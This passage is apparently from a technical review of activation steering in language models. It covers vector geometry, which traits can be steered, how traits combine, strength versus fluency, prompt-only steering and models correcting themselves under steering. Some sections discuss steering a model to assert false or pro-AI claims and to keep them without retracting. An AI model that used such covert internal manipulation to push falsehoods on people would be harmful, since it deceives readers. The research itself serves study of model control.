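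The training prompts were in seven formats, which differed in whether they included instructions, worked examples or a supplied answer. All seven had a positive effect on average and none was clearly best, although vectors trained for the same behaviour with different formats had cosine similarities as low as 0.07.

A shortage of examples doesn't explain the failures either. In his thesis, Braun repeatedly computed vectors from random subsets of the data and compared them with a vector computed from 500 pairs. For most behaviours, 150 pairs were enough for a cosine similarity above 0.95. The vectors were stable, but steering still shifted the model's answers to many questions in the wrong direction.

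Two geometric measures predicted which behaviours would work. Directional agreement is the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the difference within each pair of examples. It is high when all the pairs differ in roughly the same direction. The other measure, separability, projects the activations onto the line through the two averages and computes

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √(½(s₊² + s₋²)),

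where m₊ and m₋ are the averages of the positive and negative examples along the line, and s₊ and s₋ are their standard deviations. If the averages are at 1 and −1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, d′ is 4 and the two groups barely overlap. With standard deviations of 2, d′ is 1. If both groups follow a bell curve, a random positive example then lies further along the line than a random negative one only 76% of the time.

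Higher values of either measure went with larger steering effects and fewer questions moving the wrong way. The link between agreement and effect size is partly built into the method, however. Let dᵢ be the difference for pair i and θᵢ its angle to the steering vector v. Because v is the average of the differences,

|v| = average of |dᵢ| cos θᵢ.

If every difference has a length of 10, an average cosine of 0.8 gives a vector of length 8, and an average of 0.3 gives a vector of length 3. Behaviours with scattered differences therefore receive a smaller push at a strength of 1. The share of questions that move the wrong way is better evidence, since a short vector should weaken an effect without reversing it.

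Braun and colleagues expect their results to apply to vectors from BiPO, the preference-training method, but did not test this. Their general conclusion, that steering is unreliable when no single direction represents the behaviour, should hold for any fixed vector. Their two measures are harder to apply to likelihood training because it has no pairs of positive and negative examples. A comparable check would compute the gradient for each training prompt separately and compare the gradients' directions. If the directions vary widely, one vector is unlikely to suit all the prompts.

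A good steering vector may exist even when a contrastive dataset has poor geometry. Likelihood-trained vectors did much better than contrastive ones on AxBench, so a contrastive failure may come from how the vector was computed.

### Which traits a vector can express

Multiple-choice questions show only which answer a model prefers. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tested 36 writing preferences in longer answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each preference, such as writing in bullet points, they prompted the model to answer ordinary questions with and without it. They then averaged the activations over all tokens in each set of answers and took the difference between the two averages.

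They chose the layer and strength that gave the clearest expression of the trait while keeping an average coherence score of at least 75 out of 100. A language model judged both. These traits were consistently among the easiest and hardest to express in the two models:

| Among the ten most effective | Among the ten least effective |
|---|---|
| Bullet points | Tweet style |
| Step-by-step structure | Third-person perspective |
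| Formal tone | Question-and-answer style |
| Informal tone | Rhyme |
| Rhetorical questions | Conditional expressions |
| Capitals for emphasis | Screenplay |

For other traits, success depended on the model. Steering towards emojis worked well in Qwen but not in Llama, and the reverse was true of onomatopoeia. When steering failed, Qwen's output was more often incoherent, while Llama's was more often fluent but lacked the trait.

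Subbiah and colleagues suggest that vectors work best for traits that affect the whole text and resemble a model's usual style. Rhyme fits this explanation because it matters mainly at the ends of lines. The right word also depends on an earlier line, so the model has to turn a constant vector into a different choice each time. The explanation fits screenplays less well, because a screenplay's format affects the whole text.

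Rhyme would still be difficult with likelihood training. The sentence-recovery experiments suggest that a trained vector can reproduce one fixed poem, but to rhyme regularly in answers to new questions, the model has to find new rhymes.

Contrastive steering can also fail because a trait has little room to increase or because there is no usable training data. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) scores traits from 0 to 100 and calls a trait "natural" if the unsteered model already scores at least 70 and steering adds no more than 10 points. A "steerable" trait starts below 70 and gains at least 10 points, with a rising trend in at least one layer. The remaining traits are "intractable", including those for which the model refuses to write the positive examples that the contrastive method needs. Training on target text avoids this obstacle because the researcher can supply the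 text directly, though the model may still resist writing it.

### New tasks and several traits at once

Subbiah and colleagues next used the same vectors while the models wrote 100 emails and 125 summaries. Many traits became much weaker, especially in summaries, where an unusual style may be less natural. Second-person narration and headings transferred poorly in both models. Tweet style, one of the worst traits on the original questions, became much stronger, so a low score on one task doesn't show that a vector lacks the trait.

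The judges also differed. GPT-4.1-mini scored the original answers from 0 to 100, while GPT-4o scored the emails and summaries from −2 to 2, so some of the apparent change may come from the judges' different standards. The researchers would have to score both sets with the same judge to isolate the effect of the task.

Likelihood-trained vectors may also fail on kinds of task they weren't trained on. A vector trained on questions about AI might make the model state a claim in an answer but have little effect when the model summarises an article. Training on several kinds of task would probably reduce this risk more than adding similar questions.

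Combining traits was harder still. The table shows the average trait and coherence scores, both out of 100, when the researchers steered for two traits at once on the original questions.

| Method of combining vectors | Qwen, traits | Qwen, coherence | Llama, traits | Llama, coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the overlap, then add | 46.8 | 36.8 | 56.5 | 56.0 |
| Add at different layers | 49.9 | 40.5 | 53.0 | 47.7 |
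| Average the tuned vectors | 45.4 | 47.9 | 52.3 | 65.0 |
| Average at equal length, layer 16 | 36.5 | 97.0 | 46.2 | 94.5 |
| Average at equal length, layer 20 | 56.4 | 75.9 | 49.2 | 87.6 |

Every method produced weaker trait expression than separate steering did, by 15.7 to 40.1 points. Only the two equal-length methods kept coherence above 75 in both models. With four traits, most methods produced no measurable expression on emails and summaries.

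The equal-length method explains part of this decline. It scales n vectors to a length of 1, averages them and multiplies the result by a fixed strength α, so each trait's vector contributes a length of only α/n. If the vectors are perpendicular, their sum has length α/√n. Going from one trait to four therefore cuts each contribution to a quarter and the sum to a half. The smaller sum fits the researchers' finding that coherence improved under this method as they added traits. A higher α would restore the individual contributions but would also enlarge the sum.

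Separately trained vectors would probably interfere in the same way, since the model receives only their sum. With likelihood training, a researcher can instead write examples that show all the desired traits and train one vector on them. That vector could reflect how the traits interact, but each new combination would require another training run.

### The trade-off between strength and fluency

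Increasing the steering strength can amplify a weak effect, but it can also damage the text. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, measured this trade-off in summaries of conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They computed contrastive vectors for topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity, each from 100 pairs of texts, and tested 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters.

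As steering strength increased, the model first invented facts that suited the vector, such as happy events that were not in the source when it was steered towards positive sentiment. At still higher strengths, it repeated words associated with the vector. The invented facts are arguably the worse problem in practice, because the summary is still fluent and readers have no sign that anything is wrong. Sentiment vectors caused invented facts more often than readability vectors did, and larger models tolerated higher strengths.

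A model's safety training can narrow the range of useful strengths, as it did for toxicity. In Llama 8B, the vector had almost no effect on toxicity below a strength of 2, but the quality of the summaries fell sharply above 1. When toxic words did appear, the model often repeated them in loops. The vector alone did not reliably produce coherent toxic summaries at any strength.

The researchers also compared steering with simply asking for the property in the prompt. These are the average scores for news summaries by the one-billion-parameter Llama model:

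| Property | Neutral prompt | Prompt asks for it | Vector, strength 1 | Vector, strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus on the topic | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Positive sentiment | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Reading difficulty (lower is simpler) | 6.00 | 5.00 | 4.94 | 5.40 |
| Toxicity | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

At a strength of 1, the vector did about as well as the prompt. At 2, it affected topic and sentiment much more but made the summaries harder to read. Prompting barely affected text quality and worked about as well as steering in larger models.

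Combining prompting with steering gave the best balance between changing sentiment and preserving text quality. In Gemma 12B, an encouraging prompt with a steering strength of 0.5 changed sentiment as much as a strength of about 1.5 did without the prompt. At high strengths, the combination damaged the text even more than steering alone did.

Another option was to skip adding the vector at any token where the activation already lay further in the intended direction than the average positive example. This reduced the damage but also weakened the effect.

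The trade-off between steering strength and text quality should apply to likelihood-trained vectors, since a large addition can push activations outside their normal range however the vector was made. They also produce incoherent text when the strength is much too high. Training may even make the vector longer, because the loss keeps falling as the target's probability approaches 1 and no term in the loss limits the vector's length.

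The invented facts would be harder to interpret if the target statement were false. A model steered to say that Obama runs Apple has to state something untrue, so a researcher can't count every falsehood as damage. It would be more useful to count the unrelated facts that the model also gets wrong.

### Training the strength and steering only the prompt

*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses two problems with vectors trained by gradient descent. Choosing a strength after training can require hundreds of sample answers for each vector, and adding the vector at every token can damage the text even at the best strength.

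Their first change trains the strength α together with the vector v. This might seem pointless, since α is redundant during training. The difference lies in how training reaches a given product αv. If one step changes α by Δα and v by Δv, the product changes by

(Δα)v + α(Δv) + (Δα)(Δv).

In the second term, α multiplies the effect of every change to v. A step of 0.01 in one entry of v changes the addition by 0.01 if α is 1 and by 0.6 if α is 60. Fixing α at 1 can therefore make training too slow unless the researcher raises the learning rate.

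Bao and colleagues chose the starting values and learning rates using scaling theory, which studies how training behaves as a network becomes wider. For a residual stream with n entries, they start α in proportion to √n and the entries of v in proportion to 1/√n. The learning rates follow the same pattern. If n is 3,584 and both constants of proportionality are 1, α starts near 60 and the entries of v are about 0.017 in size. Their product is about 1, so the vector makes a substantial addition from the start of training.

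The constants still need tuning, but only once per model layer. After that, training sets the strength of every new vector.

Bao and colleagues report that training at a fixed strength of 1 doesn't produce effective vectors on AxBench. Morgulis and Hewitt trained working vectors at that strength, but they added each vector at many layers, while Bao and colleagues steered only one layer. The small additions therefore had a larger combined effect. A higher learning rate might also help at a fixed strength. Joint training doesn't let the vector represent anything new, so its advantage is probably that it makes good settings easier to find.

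The second change, called the prompt-only steering vector (PrOSV), adds the vector to just a few tokens of the prompt. The vector still influences the answer because later tokens attend to the altered prompt tokens. But nothing is added directly to the residual streams of the generated tokens, which should limit the damage to fluency.

With joint training, PrOSV outperformed ordinary vectors on AxBench. It also gave a better balance between preserving general abilities and resisting prompts meant to suppress the steered concept. In Qwen2.5-32B, the steering effect could last through contexts of around 1,000 tokens. These results are more relevant to likelihood-trained vectors than the contrastive studies are. They show that part of the damage comes from steering more tokens than necessary.

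AxBench mostly tests whether an answer mentions a concept, so PrOSV's results on it don't show that the method can impose a whole false statement. Applying a vector only to the prompt also gives less direct control over each word of the answer. GPT-2 recovered sentences from a vector at the first position, which is encouraging, but that test included no question to compete with the vector.

### Models that correct themselves

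A steered model can also correct its answer partway through. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday and technical subjects while adding an unrelated direction from a sparse autoencoder (*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*). In one case, Llama-3.3-70B began its answer to a question about probability by discussing standing, sitting and lying positions, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly correct explanation while the steering continued.

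The researchers set the steering strength so that first attempts averaged about 30 out of 100 for relevance. Llama-3.3-70B restarted its answer in 7.4% of 4,877 responses and improved in about half of those cases, so it recovered in 3.8% of responses overall. Four smaller models recovered in fewer than 1% of responses. None of 7,892 unsteered responses contained a restart. With contrastive vectors, the 70B model recovered at a similar rate, 3.6%, so the effect wasn't specific to sparse autoencoders.

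These figures count only explicit restarts, so they exclude any case where a model drifted back to the subject without comment. The five models differ in training and design as well as size, so the comparison doesn't establish that larger models resist more.

A model can correct itself without detecting the steering vector, because reading the irrelevant text is enough to cause a restart. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered copy of the model the beginning of a steered answer, it restarted in 7.0–13.5% of cases, more often than the steered model did. About 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about 50% under steering, so the vector made recovery harder.

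It is less clear why the steered model stayed on the subject afterwards. On a separate relevance scale, steered text scored 8.7 without helpful context, 30.4 after a relevant passage of the same length as the correction, and 54.5 after a real correction. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that relevant context explains only about half of the improvement. But they took the real corrections from answers that had already improved, which favours that condition and may account for part of the remaining difference.

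An instruction to stop and return to the subject raised the recovery rate from 3.8% to 14.8%. Switching off 26 features associated with self-correction lowered the rate to 2.8%, while switching off random features had no such effect. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction made it restart more often but didn't improve its success rate.

A model steered with a likelihood-trained vector may correct itself less often when the target text fits the question. "AI is superior to humans" is a relevant answer to a question about AI, even if the model would normally contradict it. The claim that Obama runs Apple is more likely to look like a mistake once the model has written it.

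The usual training loss covers only the target text, so it does not penalise a model for retracting the claim afterwards. A model could state the claim with high probability, take it back in the next sentence, and still be rated a complete success if the only measure is the target's probability. To make the model maintain the claim, a researcher would need to train on longer answers that continue to support it, and to judge the whole answer.
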